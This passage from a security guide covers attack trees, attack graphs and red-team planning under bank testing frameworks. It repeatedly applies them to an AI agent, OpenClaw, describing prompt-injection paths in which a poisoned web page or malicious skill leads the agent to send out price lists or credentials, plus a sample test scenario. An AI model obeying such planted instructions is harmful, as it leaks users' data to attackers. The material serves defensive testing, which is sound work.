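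Dependence also matters when two paths share steps. Suppose the planted instruction can make the agent send data in a chat message as well as in a web request, and the message gets through with a probability of 0.5. The probability that the agent fetches the page and follows the instruction is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The probability that at least one exit works is 1 − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9, so the attack succeeds with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If an analyst lists the web request and the chat message as separate paths, their probabilities are 0.08 and 0.05. The OR formula then gives 0.126, which is too high because it treats the shared steps as independent events in each path.

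According to Mauw and Oostdijk, calculating from the bottom up avoids this kind of error if "x AND (y OR z)" always has the same value as "(x AND y) OR (x AND z)". Least cost meets this condition, since x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z), but probability, which Schneier suggests as a value for trees, does not. An analyst can still calculate probabilities correctly by drawing each shared step only once, as in the calculation that gave 0.09, but this may not be possible in a complicated system.

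Combining several values at each leaf is even harder. Jürgenson and Willemson give rules for calculating an attacker's exact expected outcome in this case, but acknowledge that the computation grows exponentially.

### Attack graphs

An attack tree is awkward when many paths share steps or start in different places. An attack graph is a network of attacker positions and the steps that lead from one to another. Ammann, Pamula and colleagues' *A Host-Based Approach to Network Attack Chaining Analysis* defines it as the set of all attack paths. Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* used an early version to find the paths with the highest probability of success or the lowest effort.

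Each step in an attack graph has preconditions and effects, which correspond to the positions needed and gained in the clinic's table. Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002), in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, describe a network with two computers behind a firewall, one of which runs a database. The attacker wants full control of the database computer and has four kinds of attack available. One of them exploits a flaw in SSH, a remote-login service. To use it, the attacker needs:

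- at least an ordinary user's privileges on the computer they attack from
- a target that runs SSH and that they do not already fully control
- a network connection from the first computer to the target's SSH service

The effects are that the attacker gains full control of the target and that SSH stops running there.

Jha and colleagues report that red teams drew such graphs by hand, often on floor-to-ceiling whiteboards, which becomes impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Oleg Sheyner and others at Carnegie Mellon University automated the work in a 2002 paper, *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*. They used model checking, in which software searches a system's possible states for any that break a rule. Their rule was that nobody should gain full control of the database computer without setting off an alarm. A standard model checker gives one example of how someone could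 break the rule, but Sheyner's group modified theirs to give every example, and together these form the attack graph.

### Why attack graphs grow so quickly

In Sheyner's graph, each node describes the whole network at one moment, including everything the attacker controls. If an attacker could take over ten computers in any order, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of controlled computers and more than 3.6 million orders in which to take over all ten.

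*Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) reports how this affected the tool, which took about 5 seconds on the network with two target computers. When the researchers added two computers, four kinds of attack and several vulnerabilities, the tool took two hours and produced a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges (the links between nodes). Model checking took five minutes of that time, and building the graph took the rest. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, later tried the tool on ten computers with five vulnerabilities each and got a graph with 10 million edges.

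Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, avoid most of this growth by assuming that once a step's preconditions hold, nothing the attacker does can make them false again. The order of independent steps then doesn't matter, and the software needs to record only whether the attacker can ever obtain each position. The larger network above would need at most 229 nodes, one for each fact in the model. The analysis time grows as a fixed power of the network's size (polynomially) instead of exponentially.

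The assumption is not strictly true even in Jha's small network, where exploiting SSH stops the service. Ammann and colleagues mention an attack that patches the flaw it used, and they leave out the possibility that somebody catches the attacker. They argue that the approximation is usually reasonable because their laboratory had spent more than a year encoding attacks from courses for penetration testers without finding one for which it was implausible. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* objects that the assumption prevents models from representing some real situations.

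This approximation is fairly safe for defenders because it doesn't hide any working paths, though it can add paths that wouldn't work in practice. It could add many of these for an AI agent, because planted instructions may disappear when a conversation ends, and an attacker who hasn't written to the agent's memory can then lose their position. An analyst can reduce this problem by treating "instructions in this session" and "instructions in memory" as separate positions.

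### Building the graph from rules

Ou and colleagues make the same simplification in MulVAL, a tool that works out what an attacker could do by applying logical rules to facts about a network. Scanners supply the facts, such as which programs run on each computer and which computers can communicate. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a computer if they can reach a network service on it that has the right kind of flaw. Each conclusion can satisfy a condition in another rule, so MulVAL keeps applying the rules until it finds nothing new.

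In their example, an attacker who has exploited a flaw in a web server can alter files on a file server either by exploiting a second flaw to take control of it or by using file-sharing settings that give the web server too much access. The attacker then replaces a program on the file server and waits for someone at a workstation to run it.

The resulting graph resembles an attack tree in which branches can share steps. A conclusion holds if any of the rules that could produce it applies (OR), and a rule applies only if all the facts it requires are true (AND). Ou and colleagues describe Sheyner's graph as showing how an attack can happen and their own MulVAL graph as showing why. The MulVAL graph identifies the flaw or setting that makes a step possible, which is usually what defenders need to change.

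Ou and colleagues generated attack graphs for networks of 1,000 fully connected computers on an ordinary machine of the time. They cite an earlier review that found no system had analysed a network of more than 20 computers. But a compact graph can contain a huge number of paths. An earlier version of MulVAL that listed each path separately ran into exponential growth on a real network of 20 computers. Analysts of large networks therefore need ways to choose repairs without listing every path.

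### Cuts and choke points

A cut is a set of steps that includes at least one step from every path to the goal. If the defenders block every step in a cut, the attacker cannot reach the goal by any path in the graph. A choke point is a cut by itself only if every path passes through it.

In Jha's network, three of the four kinds of attack are each a cut by themselves. The attacker can reach the database without the fourth, the SSH exploit, but not without setting off an alarm. Preventing the SSH exploit would therefore ensure that someone had a chance to respond.

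An analyst can easily check a cut by deleting its steps from the graph and seeing whether the attacker can still reach the goal. This check takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

A cut is minimal if every step in it is necessary. An analyst can find a minimal cut by blocking every step and then unblocking them one at a time, keeping a step blocked only if the attacker could otherwise reach the goal. Longstaff and Wing describe a method that instead starts with nothing blocked and blocks steps until the attacker can no longer reach the goal. This produces a cut, but some of the steps blocked early may be unnecessary.

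A minimal cut may not be the smallest. In MulVAL's example, the defenders could block both ways of altering files on the file server. This cut is minimal because leaving either way open would let the attacker through, but repairing the web server also blocks both with a single change.

Jha and colleagues show that finding the smallest cut is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every graph. The problem is hard because it assumes that defenders can remove each kind of attack everywhere at once. If they removed individual edges instead, standard algorithms could find the smallest cut quickly.

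A greedy method is a practical alternative. The analyst removes the step that occurs in the most attacks, then repeats this with the attacks that remain. Jha and colleagues prove that the resulting cut is at most H(d) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times as large as the smallest one, where d is the largest number of attacks that share a single step. Attacks that use the same set of steps count as one. If d is 100, the greedy cut is at most about 5.2 times as large as the smallest. But the number of attacks can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, so even a small graph can have a huge d and a weak guarantee.

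Defenders also choose measures, such as software updates and firewall rules, and one measure may block several steps. In *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, Sheyner and Wing look for the smallest set of measures that stops the attacker. Finding this set is also NP-complete, and they use standard approximations. The smallest set may not be the cheapest, so a team should weigh the cost of each measure too.

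### Why the most common technique may not be a cut

MITRE drew an attack graph from its four OpenClaw cases and looked for the most common techniques, because it reasoned that these show which weaknesses attackers are most likely to use. These techniques include prompt injection, using the agent's tools and changing its configuration. But counting techniques doesn't identify cuts, which are sets of steps that would block every path to the attacker's goal if they were removed.

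Three of the four cases involve prompt injection, but MITRE's summary of the one-click attack doesn't mention it. Even if defenders could make prompt injection impossible, that attack would still let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. A cut for these cases therefore also needs at least one step from the one-click attack, such as the change to the agent's settings. In the exposed-interface case, the researcher could also read credentials without prompting the agent, so blocking prompt injection wouldn't stop an attacker from stealing credentials that way.

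MITRE's count is still a reasonable guide to what a team should look at early. But it comes from four cases that researchers chose to investigate, and different cases could give a different order.

### BloodHound

BloodHound, an open-source tool from 2016, is probably the best-known attack graph in everyday use. It maps networks that run on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Newer versions also cover Microsoft's cloud accounts. The nodes include users, groups and computers. The edges show how control of one node gives control of another, for example because a user administers a computer or an administrator's account has an open session on it.

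Red teams use BloodHound to find a route from an ordinary account to one that controls the whole network, and defenders use it to find routes to close. BloodHound would show the shared server in Microsoft's earlier example as a node on many routes.

BloodHound is simpler than MulVAL because most of its edges have only one precondition, control of the node where the edge begins. A standard algorithm can therefore find a shortest path quickly, even in a large company. But the shortest path may not be the easiest, since one difficult step can take an attacker longer than five routine ones. The graph also shows the network only at the time the data was collected, so a route that depends on a user's session may disappear when that user logs off. And because BloodHound deals mainly with permissions, it would miss the clinic's outdated document viewer.

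### Ratings in place of probabilities

Teams often have no data from which to estimate a probability, so they rate each path on a scale. ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles, asks for an attack-feasibility rating of high, medium, low or very low. One of the approaches it allows scores an attack on five factors. An annex suggests these points:

| Factor | Points, from easiest to hardest |
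|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

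A total of 13 or less gives a high feasibility rating, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. If several paths lead to the same harm, the team can use the rating of the most feasible one, which is similar to taking the lowest cost at an OR node.

These factors are easier to discuss than a probability. An engineer may not know whether an attack has a 3% or a 10% chance of success, but may know that it needs a month of work and confidential documents.

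The scale suits cars better than AI agents. Suppose a proficient attacker, using public information and ordinary computers, needs a week to prepare a poisoned page for OpenClaw and a month to prepare a malicious skill. If the window of opportunity is unlimited for the page and easy for the skill, the two paths score 4 and 8 points, and both rate high. The paths differ largely in how often a prepared attack works, which none of the factors measures.

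### Inconsistent ratings in OpenClaw's threat model

OpenClaw's threat model also rates each threat's likelihood and impact, then assigns a risk level. Threats with the same likelihood and impact should have the same risk level, but two pairs do not.

| Likelihood | Impact | Number of threats | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Critical | 2 | Critical |
| Medium | Critical | 2 | Critical for harvesting credentials, high for running commands |
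| High | High | 1 | High |
| Medium | High | 3 | High |
| High | Medium | 2 | High for exhausting resources, medium for evading moderation |
| Low | High | 3 | Medium |

The difference affects the order of work, because the project puts credential harvesting in its most urgent group and running commands in the next. There may be a good reason for this, such as the sandbox that now limits what commands can do by default, but a lower likelihood or impact rating would show it better than a different risk level for the same ratings. The matrix also covers only 13 of the 22 threats, although the project describes it as an index to all of them. One of the nine it leaves out is changing the agent's configuration, which the one-click attack depended on.

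"Likelihood" is also ambiguous for a step in the middle of a path. In the worked example, a malicious skill can read credentials with a probability of 0.9 once a user has installed it, but the whole path succeeds with a probability of only 0.027. The project's "medium" likelihood rating for harvesting credentials could refer to either probability. A team should decide which meaning to use before comparing that threat with one that begins a path, such as direct prompt injection.

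The low priority given to evading moderation is questionable for a similar reason. When an analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a path, halving any one of them halves the result. Better moderation could therefore protect the credentials as much as a defence around the credentials themselves, even though evading moderation does little harm on its own.

### Can guesses support a ranking?

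All these calculations are open to the objection that their inputs are guesses. Longstaff and Wing say they "arbitrarily assigned" the probabilities that an alarm would detect each kind of attack in Sheyner's network. Multiplying several guesses can give a precise-looking figure with a very large error. Attackers also adapt, so past frequencies may not predict what they do next.

However, a team that wants to choose between repairs needs only their order, which may be correct even if the probabilities are not. It can test this by changing each guess until the order reverses. In the worked example, the allowlist is better than the sandbox if both thefts do equal harm. Changing one guess at a time gives these limits:

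| Guess | Value used | When the sandbox becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the planted instruction | 0.2 | Below 0.07 |
| The skill passes moderation | 0.1 | Above 0.29 |
| Data still leaves despite the allowlist | 0.1 | Above 0.57 |
| Harm from stolen credentials, compared with the other theft | 1 | Above about 3 |

The team can be quite wrong about any of the probabilities and still choose correctly. The harm ratio is more worrying, since stolen credentials could easily do three times as much damage. The team should therefore settle the harm ratio before it spends time on more exact probabilities. It can estimate some of the probabilities by testing the agent, but not how much the user would suffer from losing a password.

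The same check works on Longstaff and Wing's example. Their software models an attacker who always chooses the best available path and has a 0.2 probability of succeeding undetected. Monitoring the connection between the two computers reduces this to 0.025, and monitoring the database computer itself only to 0.16. The 0.025 matches the probability of succeeding undetected by attacking the database computer directly, with a 0.5 chance of avoiding detection at one step and 0.05 at the next, a remote login. If that is where the figure comes from, monitoring the connection remains the better choice unless the chance of detecting the remote login is below 68%, rather than 95%. The conclusion is fairly robust, even though the inputs were arbitrary.

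Jha and colleagues let a team leave out a step's probability when the team has no basis for even a guess. The analysis can then treat that step as the attacker's choice, which gives a worst case.

Changing one guess at a time can miss errors that occur together. If the team has overestimated how well the model resists planted instructions, every path that uses prompt injection will be more likely than the team thinks. The team should therefore change related guesses together in at least one of the tests.

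None of these tests can find a branch the team left out. With the chat message as a second exit, the allowlist reduces the overall probability of theft only to 0.081, compared with 0.093 for the sandbox. The allowlist's large advantage almost disappears, although the original numbers are unchanged. A team with limited time may gain more by asking a colleague to look for missing branches than by refining the numbers on the branches it has.

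## From attack paths to a red-team plan

A team that has ranked its attack paths still has to choose which ones the red team will attempt, which attackers it will imitate, where it will start and what it must not touch. The most detailed public rules for these decisions come from banking. TIBER-EU is a European Central Bank (ECB) framework for red-team tests of financial companies, and an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), makes similar tests compulsory for the most important of these companies. Smaller organisations can use many of the same rules.

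### Choosing the paths

A path's rank reflects how much harm the team expects from it, but an exercise is worth running only if the team learns something, so the top-ranked path may not be the best one to test first. Suppose a small company uses OpenClaw to research suppliers, on a computer that also holds its price lists. The company is considering three paths.

| Path | Possible harm | Plausibility | What the company doesn't know |
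|---|---|---|---|
| A poisoned web page makes the agent send data out | A competitor gets the price lists | Researchers have done something close to it | Whether the agent would obey, and whether anyone would notice |
| A malicious skill steals credentials | A criminal gets into the company's other accounts | Researchers have published a harmful skill | Whether staff would install one |
| An outsider finds an exposed control interface | The outsider takes control of the agent | A researcher has done it | Whether the company's own interface is exposed |

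The company can settle the last question in a few minutes by trying to reach the interface from outside. The malicious skill could do the most harm, but the company can decide that only the owner may install skills without running an exercise. The poisoned page is the best choice for the red team because the company can't work out the answer without a test, and the answer could change what it does next. In the earlier calculation, an allowlist of outside addresses prevented more thefts than a sandbox for skills, but the sandbox prevented more if the agent followed planted instructions less than 7% of the time. Measuring that rate precisely would take repeated test cases rather than a short exercise.

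Teams also tend to choose several versions of the same attack. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the rules for compulsory tests under DORA, guards against this by requiring at least one scenario that makes a service unavailable, one that corrupts data and one that reveals confidential information. At the clinic, this rule would add an attack on the portal's availability and another that alters patient records. The ECB's TIBER-EU framework (2025) adds that those choosing scenarios can consider what past tests covered, so that a bank's new test doesn't repeat earlier findings.

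### The goal, the attacker and the starting position

A red team needs a goal that it can reach without causing the harm it is imitating. Bank testers call such a goal a flag. The clinic could add a fictitious patient to its database and make that patient's record the flag. If the red team reads that record, it has shown that it could have read the others.

The attacker's profile, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do, determines which paths make sense. A criminal who wants to sell patient records might send the document through the contact form, while a former employee might try an old password first. In the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), testers write each scenario from the attacker's point of view, including motives and goals. They may combine several real groups with similar aims, which gives them more techniques to choose from but makes the result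 harder to attribute to any one group.

The red team's starting position determines which defences the exercise can test. If the team starts on the internet, it may spend most of its time getting in and learn little about the clinic's internal defences. *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the Bank of England's 2024 guide to its testing scheme, recommends simulating malicious insiders and compromised suppliers because defences may be weaker inside a network than at its edge. The clinic's red team could start with the portal supplier's maintenance account, but the exercise would then not test how easily an outsider could steal that account.

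### Deciding leg-ups in advance

A leg-up is access or information that the organisation gives the red team so the team can continue along a path after getting stuck. Without leg-ups, the later steps may go untested. In the earlier OpenClaw example, the agent fetched the poisoned page and followed its instruction with a probability of 0.1. A team with one attempt and no leg-up would therefore have a 90% chance of not finding out whether the data could leave.

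The ECB points out that real attackers may have months to prepare and no legal or ethical limits. A red team has neither advantage, so the ECB's framework also lets a bank give its testers information at the start, as long as an advanced attacker with more time could have obtained it. It recommends against leg-ups that directly provide access to a flag or switch off a security control. If nobody opens the document, the clinic could therefore give the red team a program running on the administrator's laptop, but not a login to the database.

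Arranging a leg-up during the exercise causes delays and can alert the defenders, for example if somebody requests a new account for an unknown contractor. The ECB asks testers to state in the plan what each possible leg-up consists of, who grants it, how, and by what deadline. The deadline is important because testers who have nearly broken in will usually want another week, and repeated extensions may leave them too little time for the rest of the path.

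If the clinic's red team reaches the flag after being given access to the laptop as a leg-up, it has shown that the laptop leads to the records, but not that an outsider can reach the laptop. The Regulation requires the testers' final report to list the leg-ups they received. Without that list, a manager could easily think the team had completed the whole path without help.

### Rules of engagement, stopping and secrecy

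Rules of engagement set out what a red team may do and to which systems. They matter particularly in bank tests because these run on live systems, where a mistake can interrupt payments or destroy data. The European Commission prohibits testers from destroying equipment without authorisation, changing data in an uncontrolled way, deliberately interrupting critical functions, attacking systems outside the agreed scope and disclosing results without permission. The test plan must also list allowed and forbidden techniques and include ethical limits on deceiving staff. At the clinic, the rules might allow a misleading message to the administrator but forbid one that pretends a patient is dying.

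A small group inside the organisation, the control team, manages the test. Its leader can suspend the test if it threatens data, equipment or critical services. That decision is easier if the plan already lists conditions for stopping, such as patients losing access to the portal or the red team finding signs of a real intruder.

The defenders, known as the blue team, don't know about the test. According to the Regulation, they would otherwise be more alert than usual, which would distort the result. The only ones who know are the control team, the company's management body, the testers, the threat intelligence providers and the supervising authority. Where possible, they refer to the test by a code name.

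Because the test is secret, defenders may mistake it for a real attack, or the control team may mistake a real attack for the test. The ECB therefore wants testers to give the control team a list of the internet addresses, email accounts and file fingerprints they will use, as far as possible before the test starts. The control team can then check suspicious events against the list. It also needs instructions about what to avoid, since a member who visits one of the testers' websites out of curiosity might alert the defenders.

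If staff detect the red team, the control team keeps the response from escalating too far and proposes a way to continue the test in secret. This may be difficult for a small organisation. The clinic's only defender is the administrator who runs all its systems, so the director would have to manage the test with outside help.

### Leaving time for unplanned paths

An exercise that follows its plan exactly can only test paths that somebody has already thought of. If the clinic's plan relies on the outdated diagram described earlier, a red team that keeps to the plan won't discover the connection between the portal and the laptop, because the diagram leaves it out. The clinic could then receive a good result because of the same omission that made its threat model wrong.

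Defenders also respond to what the testers do. If they block the first step, a team that continues with its planned second step is no longer behaving like an attacker. The ECB describes attack scenarios as "not a prescriptive playbook" and expects testers to find another route to the flag when they meet an obstacle. The test plan should offer several options for each phase, and testers may use techniques that it doesn't list.

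TIBER-EU also allows one forward-looking scenario, called scenario X. It need not imitate a known attacker and can use unreported techniques that the testers expect to see in future. Scenario X therefore partly addresses the objection that catalogues and threat intelligence describe past attacks. If the bank hasn't chosen a scenario X by the start of active testing, it can convert one of the other scenarios later, with the agreement of the supervising authority's test manager.

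The ECB's guidance recommends structured and prescriptive timelines so that testers have a chance to reach every flag, but it also calls for improvisation. The Regulation requires approval for changes to the approved plan, including changes to its timeline, scope, target systems or flags. One workable approach is to let testers change their methods freely within the rules of engagement, but require approval for a new target. Testers will have little chance to improvise if the planned scenarios fill the whole schedule. The Regulation doesn't reserve any time for unplanned paths, so a team that wants to explore them should include that time in the plan.

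### Threat-led tests of European banks

DORA requires selected companies to undergo a threat-led penetration test, which is a red-team exercise against the whole organisation. They must do this at least every three years, although authorities can change the frequency. The requirement covers systemically important banks, as well as large insurers, payment companies and stock exchanges, unless the authority decides that a test isn't justified. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding, and TIBER-EU explains how to meet them.

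The European Commission's Regulation sets these times:

| Stage | Who does the work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First project documents | The bank | Within 3 months of the authority's notification |
| Scope | The bank | Within 6 months of the same notification |
| Threat intelligence | An outside provider | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Test plan | The testers | No fixed time |
| Active testing | The testers | At least 12 weeks |
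| Red team's report | The testers | Within 4 weeks of the end of active testing |
| Blue team's report | The defenders | Within 10 weeks of the end of active testing |
| Replay of the attack | Testers and defenders | Within 10 weeks of the end of active testing |
| Summary and repair plan | The bank | Within 8 weeks of the authority confirming that both reports are complete |

The threat intelligence provider must come from outside the bank, even when the bank uses its own staff as testers. If one company supplies both the threat intelligence and the testers, it must keep the two teams separate. The provider investigates who might attack the bank and what those attackers could discover about it, such as leaked passwords or information that employees have posted online. It then proposes scenarios that involve different attackers and techniques and together cover every critical function in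 the test.

The control team lead selects at least three scenarios, at most one of which may lack a basis in threat intelligence. The testers advise on whether each is feasible. This prevents the testers from choosing only attacks they are good at, but it relies heavily on the threat intelligence provider. If the provider overlooks a kind of attacker, the other participants may not notice.

The testers turn the selected scenarios into a test plan. For each scenario, the plan must name the attacker, their motives and goals, the functions and systems they will target, and the flags. It must describe every expected attack path in detail, including its prerequisites and the possible leg-ups with their deadlines. The prerequisites are the needed positions recorded in the table of tactics, so an analyst who has kept that table has already worked out part of the plan. The plan also contains a schedule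 for getting into the bank's systems, moving through them to the goal and getting out. The control team and the authority must both approve it.

During active testing, the testers report at least once a week. If they can't continue in secret, the bank may let them work openly with the defenders for a limited period, but only as a last resort and with the authority's approval. One method is "catch-and-release", in which the defenders detect the testers and then let them resume. The time spent working openly counts towards the 12 weeks.

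Afterwards, the defenders learn about the test and match their records to the testers' actions. Both sides then replay the attack and the response step by step. The control team also holds a purple-teaming exercise, where red and blue teams work together to find weaknesses in protection and detection, as the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) explains. They choose topics from the vulnerabilities found and, where relevant, from issues that the test couldn't cover, which can include ideas the testers had in the last week.

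The timetable sets the same deadline for the blue team's report and the replay, so a bank could meet it and still leave the testers no time to read the report before the replay. The ECB recommends holding the replay after the blue team has finished its report, which is more sensible.

### What tests of British institutions found

The Bank of England and other regulators have used the British equivalent, CBEST, since 2014. The Bank's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments, which most often involved state attackers, organised criminals or malicious insiders. In the most common scenarios, attackers compromised a supplier or deceived staff, or an insider misused their access.

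Most of the weaknesses that let these imaginary attackers through were ordinary. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders, and administrators' accounts had more access than they needed. Some helpdesks barely checked who was calling. In several findings, alarms were poorly tuned or nobody noticed data leaving the network. In others, parts of the network were poorly separated, such as software development systems and those that serve customers.

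These findings can combine into attack paths, much like the clinic's three weaknesses. For example, a tester could deceive the helpdesk to get into an employee's account, find an administrator's password in a shared folder and use it to reach a system that should have been on a separate network. This is only an illustration, because the report doesn't publish any complete path.

The findings also cast some doubt on how much the choice of attacker matters, because a moderately skilled criminal can use information found in a spreadsheet just as a state's intelligence service can. Detailed threat intelligence may still help testers choose a realistic goal and convince managers to take the scenario seriously, but the institutions could have found many of these flaws without it.

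For the first time, the report maps the testers' behaviour to ATT&CK. It counts 469 "successful tactics", or about 36 per assessment. ATT&CK had only 14 enterprise tactics in 2025, so the figure must include repeated uses or individual techniques. The Bank of England doesn't report how many institutions had each weakness, how many flags the testers reached or how often they needed leg-ups. The report is a useful list of things to check, but without these figures other organisations can't use it to estimate how likely a path is to succeed.

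### Adversary emulation plans

An adversary emulation plan lists the known behaviour of a particular attacker in an order that testers can carry out. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense keeps a public library of these plans. One covers APT29, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, and has two scenarios. In the first, an employee opens a program disguised as a document, and the attackers quickly collect files and send them out of the network. They then switch to stealthier tools, steal credentials and move to other machines. In the second, the attackers work slowly and carefully from the start until they control all the network's accounts.

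The two scenarios test different things. An alarm that reacts to large amounts of data leaving at once might catch the first attack and miss the second. Because the steps are fixed, a company can repeat them after making repairs to see whether its defences have improved. A bank's red team changes its methods as it goes, so it can't offer such a direct comparison.

The plan describes an attacker but not the target, so a team still has to connect its final steps to an asset in its own system. APT29 would be a strange choice of attacker for the clinic, but parts of the plan would still be useful there because credential theft is common. Public reports rarely describe an entire attack, so whoever writes a plan has to guess some of the steps.

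MITRE has begun similar work on attacks against AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter report that its team has written guidance and a structure for emulation playbooks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Scripts set up the test and let the user choose which model to attack. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to release the code publicly and add it to Caldera, its software for automating emulated attacks.

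This first scenario reproduces a technique and doesn't appear to follow a particular group, which is understandable because few groups are documented well enough to copy. Until more are documented, "emulation" of attacks on AI will often mean repeating what researchers have shown to be possible.

### Should AI red teams test models or systems?

AI companies often use "red teaming" to mean trying to make a model produce something harmful. Two papers from 2025 argue that this has little to do with what security teams mean by the term.

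*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should become a specialised branch of red teaming for computer security. It draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. None of the AI papers reported planning the engagement with the system's owner, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software, and none of the conventional papers reported exploiting an AI component. An attacker would use whichever part was weakest, so neither group was imitating attackers properly. The paper also criticises AI red teams for lacking formal rules of engagement and established ways to disclose flaws.

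These figures cover published research. A company's red team may well agree its rules with the system's owner and scan the system without writing a paper, so actual practice may be less divided than the literature. But the argument doesn't depend on the count, because a team that only sent prompts to the model would never have found OpenClaw's one-click attack.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, agree that current practice concentrates too much on models, but they want a different remedy. They describe red teaming as a way of questioning an organisation's assumptions and think that security teams, too, have made it overly adversarial. They propose two levels of red teaming, one that tests the model and one that examines the whole system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the problem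 needs AI at all.

That question is valuable, and asking it takes much less work before anyone has built the system. But it requires no attacker, starting position or path. If a company calls both activities red teaming, its managers could believe that somebody has tried to break into a system when a committee has only discussed it. The narrower meaning that Sinha and colleagues use is more helpful for planning an exercise.

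There is a good case for testing models by themselves. It is cheap, and researchers can repeat the same test on many models or after every update. One result can also help everyone who builds a product on that model. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't know what systems people will put it in and can't recall it, so it has to learn what it can by testing the model before release.

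Some harms also need no intrusion. If a user asks a chatbot for help making a weapon, or a chatbot worsens a user's mental illness, nobody has crossed a trust boundary without permission, so the tactics in ATT&CK are of little use. Sinha and colleagues accept that AI brings such risks and advise security teams to consult psychologists, chemists or other specialists. They also describe an opposing view: AI differs so much from other software that forcing it into the methods of computer security would hold the field back. They reply that security teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

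The owner of an AI agent needs a model-level test to estimate how often one step of an attack succeeds, and a system-level exercise to find out what the other steps are. If a new model followed planted instructions half as often, a model-level test would detect the improvement, and the poisoned page in the earlier example would succeed half as often. An allowlist would reduce the attack's success even more, but the model's test score would stay the same. One failed red-team attempt doesn't show that the model resists injection.

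The dispute also affects how findings are handled. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an AI flaw that nobody can fully repair as a class of vulnerabilities, and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. This would help OpenClaw's maintainers decide what to accept as a bug report. They could acknowledge prompt injection as a permanent weakness and still fix the particular settings that let an injected instruction send data out.

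### A one-page scenario for OpenClaw

The company that uses OpenClaw to research suppliers could turn the poisoned-page path into the following scenario. The scenario uses the fields from the ECB's guidance, scaled down for a two-week exercise.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a stranger's web page make the agent send out a price list, and would anyone notice? |
| Attacker | A dishonest competitor who can publish web pages but can't message the agent or use the company's computers |
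| Starting position | Control of a page that looks like a supplier's website |
| Flag | A fictitious price list arrives at a server that the testers control |
| Expected path | The agent fetches the page, follows the planted instruction, opens the price list and sends it out in a web request |
| Alternative | The agent sends the list in a chat message to a test account |
| First leg-up | If the agent hasn't fetched the page by the end of day 2, the owner asks it to read the page |
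| Second leg-up | If the agent hasn't followed the instruction by the end of day 5, the owner gives it the same instruction directly |
| Allowed | A second computer with the same settings as the real one, test accounts and fictitious data |
| Forbidden | Real customer data, messages to real contacts, and switching off the sandbox or any other defence |
| Stop if | Real data leaves, the agent contacts anyone outside the test, or the testers can't remove planted instructions from its memory |
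| Who knows | The owner and the testers, but not the contractor who monitors the company's computers |
| Schedule | Days 1–5 to get in, days 6–7 to reach the flag, days 8–9 for unplanned paths, day 10 to clean up and replay the attack with the contractor |

The expected path includes opening the price list, because an attacker who fully controls the agent still gets nothing of value if the agent can't open it.

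The second leg-up assumes that the attacker already controls the model. An agent is more likely to obey its owner than a web page, so success with this leg-up is no measure of how well the model resists injection. It does show whether the other defences would stop the data from leaving. The testers should report this result separately from any attempt in which the web page alone was enough to take control of the model.

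The testers also need to make sure that only the second computer can open the page, or a stranger's agent might read it and follow the instruction too. Using a separate computer protects the company's real data, but the testers won't learn whether the employee who normally works with the agent would notice something odd. The company could test that later with the real agent, once it knows how the copy behaves.

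## From attack paths to test cases

A red team may try a path only once or twice during an exercise. That can reveal surprises, but it isn't enough to measure how often a step works or whether a repair made a difference. For that, the team needs test cases it can run many times and repeat whenever the system changes.

### What a test case contains

An entry in the table of positions already contains most of a test case, because it gives the position an attacker needs, the technique and the position gained. The testers start in the first position, try the technique and check whether they have reached the second. They also need to name the control that should stop or detect the step, and to plan a harmless comparison run of the same test without the attack.

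Testers should decide what counts as success before they start, and choose something they can check in a log, such as a fictitious price list arriving at their server. With a vaguer criterion, such as "the agent misbehaved", people may disagree afterwards about whether the test succeeded.

Naming the control in advance helps because attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defences. If a poisoned page achieves nothing because it loaded too slowly, that doesn't show that the company's defences work. Testers can check by repeating the attack on a separate copy of the system with the control switched off. If the attack still fails, the original failure isn't evidence that the control works.

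The comparison run shows whether the agent would have done the same thing anyway, and whether the control gets in the way of normal work. A filter that blocked every web page would pass any test of indirect prompt injection, but nobody could use the agent for research. The comparison matters most for steps that look the same whether or not somebody means harm. For example, when an agent reads websites all day, a request that carries a stolen price list may look much like a request for another supplier's page. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) calls these steps ambiguous techniques, and scores the logs that might reveal them on criteria such as precision, noise and how hard they are to evade.

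### Three tests for the poisoned page

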